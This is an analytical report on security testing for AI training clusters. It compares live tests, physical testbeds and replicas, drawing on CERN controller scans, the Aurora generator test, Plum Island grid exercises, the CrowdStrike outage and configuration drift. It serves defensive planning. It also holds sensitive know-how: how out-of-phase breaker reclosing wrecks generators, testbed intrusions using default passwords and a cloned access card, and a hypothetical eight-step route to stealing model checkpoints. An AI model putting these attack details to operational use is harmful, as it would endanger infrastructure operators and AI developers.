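The accidents Duggan describes show what can happen, but not how often. Duggan's guide doesn't give dates, company names or the number of similar tests that went well. Eighteen years later, the NIST guide still cited the same three accidents, and its list of accidental events included no newer case in which a security test caused the damage. This might mean that testers have become more careful, that controllers have improved or that companies don't disclose their accidents.

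NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (January 2026) proposed moving the list of incidents to a web page, as part of a fourth revision that would also cover building automation and digital twins in more depth. More frequent updates would help, but a list of accidents cannot provide a failure rate because it leaves out the tests that went well. The database of more than 135 industrial security incidents that Lüders cited in 2007 has the same problem. There seems to be no public survey of how many live tests plant operators have run and how many went wrong.

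CERN's tests provide a rate, although it is old and comes from a test stand. *(No) Security in Automation!?* (Lüders, 2008) reports 53 tests on just over 30 devices from seven manufacturers. Most of the devices were programmable logic controllers, and some were tested on several firmware versions. Testers scanned them with Nessus, a popular vulnerability scanner that tried about 10,000 checks. They also ran a denial-of-service attack, which aims to overwhelm or disable its target.

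| Test | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nessus scan | Completed, with at most minor problems | 68% |
| Nessus scan | Completed, with serious security holes | 15% |
| Nessus scan | Device crashed | 17% |
| Denial-of-service attack | Device still answered a ping | 75% |
| Denial-of-service attack | Device stopped answering until someone switched it off and on | 25% |

At this crash rate, it would be hard to scan a whole plant safely. If each of 20 controllers had an independent 17% chance of crashing, the chance of all 20 surviving a scan would be 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. Even at a 1% risk per device, a scan of 100 devices would crash at least one 63% of the time.

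These figures may overstate the danger of a ping sweep, which is much gentler than a full Nessus scan. CERN didn't publish a crash rate for ping sweeps alone, so the accidents with the robotic arm and the wafers could have been very bad luck. Newer firmware also tended to do better. The crash rate in Nessus scans had been 21% when CERN first reported results in 2005.

In another respect, the figures probably understate the danger, because the devices in the main tests were fully configured but idle. When CERN repeated some tests on controllers that were continuously exchanging data, as they would in a working plant, the controllers were much more likely to lose communication. An idle spare can therefore pass a test that would crash the same model in use. This is a serious limitation of the offline trials that Sandia and NIST recommend, but testers can reduce it by giving the spare a realistic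 workload.

Controllers have changed since 2008, but some are still fragile. When CERN complained to manufacturers about its results, one response was that there was "no market demand for having security in PLCs" (programmable logic controllers). Two decades after the first tests, CERN's *Computer Security* column described recent penetration tests in which the laboratory's custom-made circuit boards for fast feedback control stopped working when they received malformed packets. Staff had to reinstall the firmware on some of them. The column doesn't give the number of devices that passed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

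On this evidence, scanning unfamiliar controllers on a live plant without preparation would be reckless. The evidence doesn't show that live tests are too dangerous in general, especially if testers have already tried the same tools on the same controller model under load.

### Which parts of a training cluster resemble a plant?

No public study seems to have measured how the equipment in an AI training cluster responds to security scans, so the comparison below combines documented facts with inference.

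| Component | What is documented | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Security staff routinely scan ordinary servers, which they can usually restart with little disruption | Servers with accelerators are about as tolerant |
| Cooling and power controls | NIST counts building automation as operational technology | Some data centre controllers would crash under a scan |
| Baseboard management controllers | They are small computers with their own firmware and control over a server | Some would freeze or restart under a scan |
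| Network switches | Copying traffic for monitoring can slow industrial networks | It could also slow a training network |
| Training job | One failed accelerator can halt the whole run | Scan traffic could delay a node enough to slow the run or stop it |

In an AI developer's data centres, the cooling and power controls are the closest match to a plant's control systems. An article in CERN's *Computer Security* column says that the laboratory's control network runs its particle accelerators as well as its electricity, cooling and ventilation, which data centres also need. If a scan froze the controllers for a hall's cooling, the AI chips there would have to slow down or shut off before they overheated. That could affect hundreds of machines at once, far more than the few spares that developers keep for routine failures.

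The risk from testing baseboard management controllers is less certain. Like plant controllers, they have limited processing power and run specialised software, but they don't do the machine's main work, so a server may well keep training while its management controller restarts. The larger danger is that a malfunctioning controller could switch the server off or leave staff unable to repair it remotely.

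Like an industrial process, a training job is sensitive to timing, because a delay on one node holds up the rest. Scanning a node uses some of its processor time and network capacity. The effect would probably be too small to notice on most nodes, but thousands of simultaneous scans could add up to a noticeable one. An interrupted job can restart from a checkpoint, though, whereas the chip factory could not recover its wafers.

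Training clusters also contain far more identical parts than most plants. When CERN scanned its mixed collection of devices, some crashed and others did not. A cluster may have thousands of management controllers of the same model with the same firmware. A message that crashes one could crash them all, so a scan of the whole cluster might do no harm or might disable every controller at once. The earlier calculation is therefore a poor guide to a cluster, because it treats the probabilities as independent. Identical parts also make preparation easier, because a developer can learn a lot about thousands of controllers by testing one, as long as that one is doing its normal work. The developer can then scan a few live units, wait, and continue in small batches.

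Most of Duggan's safer methods would work in a cluster, and some would be easier there than in a plant. Engineers configure the nodes with central software, so testers can get much of their inventory from that software's records instead of following cables. Listening to traffic would be harder because there is so much of it inside a training cluster, but it would be more practical on the separate, quieter networks that often connect management controllers and building systems.

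To test its cooling controls, a cautious developer could begin by reviewing configuration files and firmware versions, then attack a spare controller connected to simulated sensors. If the spare keeps working, testers could scan one live controller whose backup is already running, with facilities staff beside it who can operate the cooling by hand. They would have no good reason to test in a live hall whether an intruder could turn off all the cooling, because they can test that on spare equipment or in a new hall before the accelerators arrive.

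## Grid testbeds built from real equipment

Testers who attack spare equipment can let an attack run until something breaks. Researchers in the US power industry did this with a single generator in Idaho in 2007. About a decade later, others used a small working grid on Plum Island, New York, to practise recovering from attacks. Both testbeds were made of real machinery, while cheaper ones keep the real controllers and simulate some or all of the plant.

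### How a circuit breaker destroyed a generator

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator in three minutes by sending commands to the circuit breaker that connected it to a power grid. The project, Aurora, took almost a year to plan and cost over $2 million, as Waltman reports in *Aurora*.

Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, writes in *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* that a 5,000-horsepower engine drove a generator whose rating the manufacturer had reduced from 3.8 to 2.8 megavolt-amperes for heavy duty. The generator was small compared with a unit at a large power station, which may be rated at hundreds of megavolt-amperes. Industry experts installed it as they would have at a real site.

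A generator on a grid turns in step with the others, so its voltage rises and falls at the same moments as the grid's. If the breaker connecting it to the grid opens, the engine keeps driving the generator but no power flows out, so the generator speeds up and its voltage runs ahead of the grid's. If the breaker then closes, the grid forces the generator back into step, and the sudden torque, or twisting force, strains the shaft. Engineers express the gap between the two voltages as an angle, and at 180 degrees the voltages are opposed. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a study for the power industry's research institute, EPRI, puts the greatest torque at about 120 degrees.

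After the breaker opens, the generator's frequency rises each second by

f × P / (2 × H × S)

where f is the grid's frequency, P the power the generator was delivering, S its rating and H its inertia constant, which measures in seconds how strongly the spinning parts resist a change of speed. EPRI's example is an 800 megavolt-ampere machine that delivers 400 megawatts to a 60-hertz grid and has an inertia constant of 5 seconds. Its frequency rises by 3 hertz per second, so the gap reaches 120 degrees after 0.47 seconds. A machine with an inertia constant of 1 second, running at its full rating, would get there in 0.15 seconds.

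These times matter because protective relays, which open breakers when something goes wrong, wait briefly to avoid reacting to harmless disturbances. Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, puts the typical delay at about 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second. By then the gap is far past 120 degrees for the lighter machine but only 34 for EPRI's larger one, and EPRI treats anything up to about 40 as tolerable. One common type of relay, which reacts to high frequency, is slower. EPRI calculates that it would take 0.4 seconds on the larger machine, by which time the gap would be 86 degrees.

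In Idaho, the operators opened and closed the breaker repeatedly. Zeller counts more than a dozen shocks, with torque up to five times normal. Control Global's *18 years later* (2025) reports that the test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator. The engineers had modelled the test for weeks, and the laboratory had already damaged a small motor in the same way. Zetter writes in *The True Story of the Computer Worm* that the violence still surprised them.

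### Did the result apply to generators in service?

The test showed that someone who controls a breaker can wreck a large machine using commands the breaker normally accepts, but not how an outsider would get that control. Zeller points out that an attacker would need to know how the local power system was connected, break into a communications channel and get past the relay's passwords, and that the demonstration treated these obstacles as trivial.

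Engineers also disagree about whether the generator's normal protection was working. Zeller, who presented the paper for the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, says the testers disabled the synchronism check as part of the simulated attack. That check stops a breaker from closing when the voltages on its two sides don't match. Zeller adds that the machine lacked vibration switches and a limit on engine speed. Weiss replied in Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* that independent consultants had set up the protection to industry standards and that all of it was on, including the synchronism check and vibration sensors.

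Neither Zeller nor Weiss was neutral. Zeller's paper came from a company that made protective relays. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* discloses that Weiss supported two utilities that were trying out special devices against Aurora attacks. The US government released 840 pages about the project in 2014, but Weiss was still contesting the point in 2025.

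If the check was off, an attacker must first reprogram a relay, and utilities can concentrate on keeping intruders out of relays. If it was on, ordinary protection is too slow and utilities need extra equipment. The two sides partly agree, because Zeller also says that standard protection will not stop a well-executed attack. A check on the generator's own breaker doesn't help if the attacker uses a breaker elsewhere on the line. To protect the rest of the laboratory's grid, the Idaho testers used only the generator's breaker, so they never tried this. Anyone who destroys equipment in a test should record which safeguards were on, or the owner won't know which to fix.

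EPRI's analysis gives a better way to judge the risk to a particular generator. Designers already build generators to survive a sudden short circuit at their terminals. EPRI compares the torque from that short circuit with the torque from closing the breaker at the worst angle:

reclosing torque / short-circuit torque = 2.6 × G / (G + L)

Here G is the generator's reactance, a measure of how much it resists a sudden change in current, and L is the reactance of everything between the generator and the main grid. If L is close to zero, reclosing produces 2.6 times the torque the designers allowed for. If L is more than 1.6 times G, reclosing produces less torque than a short circuit would. A generator at the end of a long line may therefore survive a reclosing that would wreck the same machine next to a strong grid, although EPRI warns that smaller shocks also shorten the shaft's life. Weiss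 reports that researchers at the laboratory expected large steam units to be more fragile than the diesel because steam units have narrower design margins, but the test couldn't confirm this.

Accidents provide some evidence about generators in service. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff at the Canadian utility unknowingly connected a generator 180 degrees out of phase. The crew noticed a disturbance but blamed a slight drift in the breaker's timing and continued with other tests. Evidently, one out-of-phase connection does not always wreck a generator at once. A wiring error had inverted a voltage signal used by the synchronism check and two other synchronising devices. A replica with correct wiring would not have revealed the error, because all three would have worked.

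### A month-long blackout on Plum Island

The Aurora test stopped when the machine broke. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a larger testbed to study recovery after an attack. Its RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) developed tools for restarting a grid while attackers are still inside its networks. Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* reports that the whole programme cost $118 million, including research on the tools.

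The University of Illinois built the testbed from equipment that North American utilities commonly use. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes miniature substations that worked like full-sized ones, with extra safeguards for the equipment and its operators. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* adds that the substations sat in trailers across the island, with overhead lines and 40 or 50 circuit breakers. The lines carried 13.2 kilovolts. The island's working animal-disease laboratory had a separate power supply, so the teams could black out their own grid without affecting anyone else.

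More than 100 people took part in the seven-day exercise in November 2018, according to Defense One (2018). They included staff from the New York Power Authority, Duke Energy and other utilities, members of the National Guard, and researchers with tools to test. In the scenario, large parts of the US grid had been down for a month and the backup batteries at power plants and substations were empty (Sobczak, 2018, *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*).

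The participants had to carry out a black start, restarting a grid without outside power. Large power plants need electricity to start, so crews begin with a small generator and energise one substation after another until they reach a larger plant. Two fictional utilities each had a control centre. One had orders to keep power flowing to a derelict laboratory, which the scenario treated as vital to national defence, and the other had to build a path of live substations to help it. Inflatable figures above the laboratory flapped for as long as it had power. A red team attacked both utilities throughout the work.

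DARPA held seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020, making each one harder than the last. The later ones took place on the island. By the sixth, three utilities had to restart separately and then join their grids.

### What a desk exercise would have missed

In a desk exercise, participants talk through their response to a scenario. The organisers tell them what has happened, and they don't have to test whether their decisions would work. NERC's national exercise, GridEx, left out black starts because they would have made it harder to keep every participant engaged, according to E&E News' *DOE to vet grid’s ability to reboot after a cyberattack*.

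On Plum Island, participants often didn't know the state of their own grid. The attackers falsified sensor data so that closed breakers appeared open. They dimmed one device's screen, and repair crews wasted time on equipment they thought was dead. They also disabled the online portal operators used to check components. In 2018, one utility stopped trusting its computers and sent people out to operate switches by hand, as Ukrainian utilities had done after a real attack in 2015.

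In one exercise, the teams restored power across the island and started cheering, but the grid collapsed again moments later. Crews learned to remove malicious software from each substation before connecting it to the others, because one infected substation could bring down the rest. Near the end of the 2018 exercise, the organisers released a data-wiping program that forced participants to rebuild much of their network configuration.

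Grid operators and security specialists had trouble understanding each other, and one shift operator arrived determined to manage without the specialists. Researchers sometimes mistook normal grid activity for an attack. The programme's manager attributed this to paranoia among people stuck on an island, but it also shows how the setting affects a test of detection. Everyone there knew that attacks were coming, whereas staff in an ordinary control room are more likely to dismiss a real attack as a fault.

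The equipment also exposed weaknesses in the researchers' tools. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the testbed, said that some tools relied on assumptions that "likely wouldn't hold" in a real emergency (Roehrs, 2020, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*). One team had built a sensor to detect malicious software from a controller's radio emissions. At its first exercise, the sensor could not handle outdoor conditions, and its readings were too uncertain to use in real time. The team had fixed both problems by the last exercise, when utility staff and the National Guard operated the tools themselves.

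DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid. This is encouraging but hard to assess, because DARPA paid for the tools and its account doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates. The evidence about what goes wrong is stronger, because experienced operators saw each failure happen on working equipment.

### Real controllers, simulated plants

Sandia National Laboratories' SCEPTRE software can represent a much larger system for less money than a testbed built entirely from real equipment. Stamp (2016), in *Cyber Security R&D for Control Systems*, describes networks that mix simulated devices, emulated devices running on substitute hardware, and real controllers and relays. These devices exchange messages in real industrial protocols and connect to a simulation of the physical process, such as the flow of power through a grid. If an attacker makes a relay open a breaker,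 the simulated grid changes and the other devices receive the new readings. Stamp argues that full testbeds are expensive to build, configure and maintain, and that a few devices on a laboratory bench may lack the context of a larger network.

Sandia has combined emulation with real equipment to study the security systems that protect nuclear sites. Red teams may not attack these systems while they are in use, so the laboratory has a physical copy with sensors, cameras, badge readers and alarm consoles. *Emulytics for Cyber-Enabled Physical Attack Scenarios* (Clem, Urias and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack on the copy. The tester hid wireless equipment in a communications box at a remote bunker, connected to it from about a kilometre away and guessed an administrator's password. The tester then registered a blank access card and walked into the protected area. The extra equipment cost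 less than $400, and nobody had changed the system's configuration to make the attack easier.

The team then emulated the control software, the controller and the signals from sensors. It left out the serial wiring between the sensors and the controller, and represented each sensor as either triggered or not. In such a model, a tester could still guess the password and register the card, but couldn't discover that the box at the bunker was easy to tamper with unless somebody had thought to include that weakness. Sandia planned to develop attacks in both environments and compare the results. A developer with an emulated cluster could make the same comparison to find where its emulation is wrong.

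NIST built its control-system testbed mainly to measure whether security products slow down industrial equipment. *An Industrial Control System Cybersecurity Performance Testbed* (Candell, Zimmerman and Stouffer, 2015) describes two parts. In the first, real controllers, switches and a firewall run a simulated chemical plant. The plant becomes unstable without constant control, and it runs more efficiently as its reactor approaches the pressure at which it must shut down, so an attacker needs to raise the pressure only slightly to force a shutdown. Because the plant is simulated, researchers can repeat such attacks without danger. In the second part, two real industrial robots move parts between simulated machining stations.

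Singapore's Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) has real pumps, valves, sensors and controllers. In a 2025 exercise, visiting teams attacked it and two related testbeds, one for water distribution and one for electricity. One team's report, *CISS 2025* by Gingele, Schladt and colleagues (2025), says the organisers allowed three hours for exploring the network and four for attacking it, and put 20 addresses off limits. The team found default passwords on several devices, and controllers that accepted commands from anyone on the network. It used this access to manipulate both water systems. One attack it describes stops a tank of untreated water from filling.

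The open controllers are a warning for any plant that uses the same models in the same way. The default passwords are weaker evidence about real plants, because the owner of a training testbed has less reason to change them. The team's attacks on outdated Windows machines all failed, but four hours of testing is too short to show that those machines are secure. The testbed also no longer matched the network recordings supplied to the team. The recordings contained a router's password, but a different model with a different password had replaced that router before the attack.

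| Testbed | Real parts | Simulated or missing parts |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Generator, engine, breaker and relays | The attacker's route to the breaker |
| RADICS | Substations, power lines, generator and utility staff | Full-sized equipment, customers and the wider grid |
| SCEPTRE | Selected controllers and relays | The physical process and most devices |
| NIST | Controllers, network equipment and two robots | The chemical plant and the machining stations |
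| SWaT | Controllers, pumps, valves and sensors | A utility's staff and customers |

### What physical equipment adds and lacks

Real equipment can fail in ways nobody put into a model. The Aurora engineers knew the generator would be damaged, but learned how badly only when it broke. Testers can destroy a machine only if its owner is willing to replace it, so ownership matters as much as realism. Some devices were off limits to testers even on SWaT.

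A testbed still lacks a real utility's settings, staff and daily traffic. Plum Island's grid followed common practice among utilities, so it didn't contain any particular company's wiring errors or forgotten accounts. The US Department of Energy has narrowed this gap in Liberty Eclipse, the continuation of the island exercises. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) reports that utilities help make the island's grid resemble their own, and bring their usual tools and response plans. They cannot reproduce the changes that a live grid accumulates over years, or a normal week's work on it. The exercises remain valuable because few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* (2024).

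For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to Aurora would be a rack of accelerators that testers are allowed to ruin. They could corrupt firmware until a server no longer starts, then time how long staff take to recover it. Cooling equipment should be tested the same way. Weiss reports that a utility's reclosing damaged chiller motors at a US data centre, and that nobody could establish whether the reclosing was deliberate.

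The cost should not be a serious obstacle. Aurora's $2 million would rent 100,000 B200 accelerators for about two hours at the November 2026 price. But some failures appear only at full scale. The power swings that Meta saw while training Llama 3 would not occur on one rack, so a developer would have to simulate them or test on something much larger, such as a prototype data centre.

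## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and how test environments drift

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update that sent more than 8 million Windows machines into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update had passed CrowdStrike's checks, and the feature it used had passed a stress test on various operating systems. A replica of a training cluster can give its owner the same false confidence, and this becomes more likely as the replica drifts from the real cluster.

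### How the update passed its tests

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Between software releases, CrowdStrike updates the sensor with files of patterns to look for, so that it can detect new attacks. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data, not code.

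CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, a mismatch that five checks failed to detect. Any pattern that examined the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of its list and crash the machine.

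| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor software | Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor didn't need to read it |
| Stress test | The test pattern matched any possible value |
| First releases to customers | These patterns also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
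| Validation of the July update | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

The July update contained two new patterns, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike ran the patterns through its validator but, as The Stack pointed out, did not try them on real machines first. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, based on the times in Converge Digest's *CrowdStrike cites errors with its QA process*.

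A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million machines affected and waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases. It also now tests every field with something other than a wildcard and runs each new pattern before release.

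This was a quality failure that involved no real or simulated attack, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that attackers could not have exploited the bug. It still shows how a test environment can mislead. The crash needed four conditions: a definition with 21 fields, code that supplied 20 values, no check on the length of the list, and a pattern that examined the last field. The test environment met only the first three, so the tests did not trigger the crash. A replica can likewise lack one condition that an attack needs, and a red team working on it would then report that the attack had failed.

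CrowdStrike needed to use more varied test inputs and to test the July patterns themselves. More realistic test machines would not have helped, because the test machines already had the flawed software. The earlier patterns ran on customers' machines without trouble, so live use had not revealed the flaw either. Microsoft's certification programme could not have caught the problem, because it tested each sensor release with the pattern files that existed at the time.

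Other companies have also been less careful with configuration than with code. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) studied 30 software incidents, including a global outage caused by a configuration change. The organisation released code one region at a time, over hours or days, but could send configuration changes worldwide in seconds.

### Five kinds of difference

If a replica differs from the live system, tests on the replica can miss real weaknesses or find ones that the live system doesn't have. The examples below apply this to a training cluster.

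| Difference | Live weakness it could hide | False weakness it could create |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and versions | The live scheduler runs an older version with a known flaw | The replica still has a default password |
| Permissions and leftover accounts | A former engineer's account still opens the checkpoint storage | Every tester is an administrator on the replica |
| Data | An old script on a live server contains a password | Dummy files lack the access labels that protect real ones |
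| Scale and load | Alerts arrive late when the logging system is busy | A small login server crashes under traffic that the live one could handle |
| Outside connections | A supplier's maintenance link leads into the live cluster | Without the company's sign-on service, the replica accepts simple passwords |

Wrong settings in a test environment can create false weaknesses or hide real defects. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) notes that a development environment can expose internal ports and use default credentials while passing all its functional tests. These are false weaknesses if the live system lacks them. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, the test environment hid a real defect because it was set to store temporary data on the local machine. It therefore never ran the faulty code that the live system used to read such data from other machines.

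Differences in permissions and data between a replica and the live system mostly hide weaknesses, because a new replica lacks the live system's leftover accounts and files. Excessive permissions can last for years, since people rarely complain about having too much access. Whether an access rule is safe can also depend on which files the system holds. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a website whose administrator blocked public access to database files ending in ".sql". A compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", which included administrators' account details, stayed open to everyone. A replica without that file would have appeared secure.

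Xiang and colleagues compared 193 publicly shared website packages with the official versions and found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 of them. The most common type, with 46 cases, was an exposed internal interface meant only for testing. Maintainers confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities but rejected eight reports, some because they used the package only on an internal network. Whether a weakness is real can therefore depend on connections outside the package.

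Differences in scale and load also tend to hide problems. Sillito and Kutomi found that test environments often couldn't reproduce live traffic, didn't run for long enough, and missed unusual error states. In one case, new code filled the disks with log entries, but this took longer than the test had lasted. Test traffic can also be unrealistically heavy. *Preproduction Deploys* (2021) reports that the education company Coursera launched at most two degrees a month, while its test system created hundreds a day.

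### What researchers have measured

Many companies now define their servers, networks and permissions in files, a practice called infrastructure-as-code. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and creates what they describe. Cloud researchers usually define drift as a difference between the live system and these files. Drift matters for testing because a replica built from the files may not match the live system.

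Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, found in interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass the infrastructure-as-code files to fix urgent faults, tune performance and add temporary logging. These changes become drift if nobody copies them back into the files. Drift can also be present from the start because, according to Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) in *RIVA*, a bug in the set-up code can create a machine without the right firewall rules or apply permissions to only some of the services that need them.

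There is less evidence on how often drift occurs. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, reports that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week, but the figure comes from Firefly, which sells tools for managing drift. Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto (2025), in *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments*, interviewed 17 practitioners from different companies between 2021 and 2023. Six still configured systems by hand. Five thought their measures against configuration differences were sufficient, five thought them partly sufficient and four thought them insufficient. The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so these proportions may not apply more widely.

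Docker packages a program and the software it needs into an image, following a recipe called a Dockerfile. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 public software projects and could build an image for 1,123 of them. Solarin then built each image twice with the same tools.

| Result of building twice | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical images | 30 | 2.7% |
| Identical after standardising timestamps | 209 | 18.6% |
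| Still different | 884 | 78.7% |

The last figure exaggerates the security problem, because many of the remaining differences were in logs, caches and other harmless files. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) also uses a looser standard, closer to what a security tester needs, under which two images match if they contain the same components at the same versions. But some of Solarin's recipes failed this standard too, because they didn't specify exact versions, so a later build could install newer software.

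A recipe is also incomplete without the options chosen when someone ran it. *Taming the Drift* (2026) reports that an earlier collection of failed builds left out these options and details of the hardware platform, so 38% of the failures would not reproduce on another machine.

### An attack that needs eight conditions

Suppose the theft of a checkpoint needs all of these conditions:

1. A stolen credential works from outside the office.
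2. The login server has a particular flaw.
3. A script on that server contains a password.
4. The password still works.
5. The scheduler accepts jobs from that account.
6. Those jobs can read the checkpoint storage.
7. The checkpoint is not encrypted.
8. The firewall allows a large upload.

If each condition has a 0.95 probability of being the same on the replica and the live cluster, and the matches are independent, the probability that all eight match is

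0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

An attack that succeeds on the replica therefore has about a one in three chance of encountering at least one condition that differs on the live cluster. For all eight conditions to match with probability 0.95, the developer would need each one to match with probability 0.994. Checking the eight conditions directly, as in the earlier three-step example, would usually be easier.

Now suppose the attack fails on the replica, but only because the firewall blocks the upload. It would work on the live cluster if the firewall there differs and the other seven conditions match. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or about 3.5%, which is low for one attack. But if the red team has 20 such near misses, and these are also independent, the chance that at least one would work on the live cluster is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51%.

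Independence means that a difference in one condition does not make differences in the others more or less likely. Assuming independence is often unrealistic, because several settings may come from the same piece of code. Abuzakuk and colleagues warn that one bug in such code can spread widely. When conditions are linked in this way, the probability that they all match changes, even though each one still matches with probability 0.95.

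| How the differences are related | Probability that all eight match |
|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0.60 |
| They are independent | 0.66 |
| Two pieces of code control four conditions each | 0.90 |
| One cause controls all eight | 0.95 |

The first row is the lowest possible value, 1 − 8 × 0.05, so assuming independence is fairly pessimistic about a single attack. But when differences between the replica and the real system share a cause, the replica is wrong in many places at once, and a whole series of failed attacks may be misleading for the same reason. The 0.95 is only an illustration, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often the conditions that matter to attackers match.

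### Building from the same code and checking for differences

The simplest way to reduce drift is to build both environments from the same code. One engineer interviewed by Nazário and colleagues used the same Terraform files for every environment and changed only the parameters. This prevents many accidental differences, especially if the files specify exact software versions, as Solarin recommends. The parameters can still differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

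Terraform also cannot detect anything that engineers created without it. If somebody set up a server by hand during an emergency and then forgot it, a replica built from Terraform's files will lack that server, even though it may be the easiest way into the live system. Reapplying the files to the live system would not remove the server, but it would undo manual changes to anything Terraform manages. If one of those changes was an urgent security fix, the weakness would return.

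Yang and colleagues built an AI system that updates the files instead. It reads the cloud provider's log of every change and writes the missing code. It produced a correct update within three attempts for up to 97% of 372 test cases, and on the first attempt for about 80%. The researchers created these cases, modelling them on common operations, so real changes may be harder. A developer that runs its own cluster would need an equally complete log.

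Automated comparison can find the remaining differences but produces many alerts. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes to a test system, of which eight affected security and 34 were routine automatic scaling. Terraform's own comparison reported all 62. A tool that ranked changes by severity, with access rules and permissions at the top, reduced this to 17 alerts and kept seven of the eight security changes. The paper describes this as 94% coverage, although seven out of eight is 88%. The tool also failed to scan 80% of the project folders at first because files were missing, so anyone relying on a clean result should confirm that the scan ran.

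Two systems with identical settings can still behave differently. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a bug in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models. LiteLLM accepted and stored a setting for how long to keep temporary data, but one part of the software ignored it and always used 60 seconds. If only one of two systems had this bug, comparing their settings would not reveal the difference. For important security rules, testers should try the forbidden action on both systems and compare the results.

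The checking tools can also be wrong. Abuzakuk and colleagues gave AI agents faulty monitoring tools that returned empty results, and the agents completed only 27% of their diagnostic tasks. Requiring them to check each property in two ways raised this to 50%. Current models would probably do better than the open-weight model in the experiment, but the second check would still be useful.

### Cloning machines and replaying traffic

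Cloning copies a machine's disk, including old accounts and scripts that nobody remembered to put in the code, but many common tools do not copy its memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that Docker has no way to clone a running container, and that snapshots from another popular service save only files. Such a clone could lack an administrator's open session or a password that a program had loaded, both of which an intruder might steal from the original machine.

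Security hardware can also prevent a clone from working. Intel's SGX protects selected programs from the rest of the machine and encrypts their saved data with keys that depend on the host. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) explains that another host cannot decrypt this data. Testers would have to set up the clone with new keys, so they could miss mistakes in how the live system handles its own.

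A clone starts to drift as soon as the live system changes. It also contains real passwords and perhaps real weights, so the developer must either protect it as carefully as the original or remove those secrets and accept a less accurate test. Xiang and colleagues avoided copying the data. Their test program ran on a separate network and could read live files and databases but not change them. This works well for checking access rules, but not for testing whether an intruder could alter a checkpoint.

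Replaying recorded traffic makes a replica busier and more realistic. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra et al., 2026) describes how Meta tests changes to its recommendation systems with requests that real users sent one to four hours earlier. In one case, replay repeatedly triggered a timing fault that had rarely occurred under ordinary traffic.

The recordings are far from complete because Meta samples only between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800 requests. At the lower rate, a type of request that users make 1,000 times during the recording period has about a 1% chance of appearing at all. The replay also loses the order of actions within a user's session and the way requests overlap.

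Recorded traffic is a poor guide to what attackers might do, because attackers look for things that ordinary users don't request. Xiang and colleagues changed access rules on copies of five real web systems and measured how many of the changes each method could detect.

| System | Replaying old requests | Trying every combination of user, file and action |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 80% | 100% |
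| University course site | 80% | 100% |
| Research centre site | 15% | 100% |
| Research group site | 11% | 100% |
| Company web proxy | 0% | 100% |

Wikipedia's logs covered 18 years and the company's covered 1.4 days. Trying every combination took less than ten minutes on four of the systems and 1.2 hours on Wikipedia, so a developer could reasonably do the same for the permissions on its checkpoint storage.

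Replay can also damage live systems if the replica is still connected to them. Meta keeps some connections because copying every service would tie up scarce accelerators, and some data stores change too quickly to copy accurately. In one test, faulty code sent malformed data to a shared live service and disabled machines with accelerators until someone restarted them. Meta now sends test traffic to separate copies of some services. Over 90 days, these copies had more than 200,000 crashes, many of them repeats of the same fault, without directly affecting the machines that served users.

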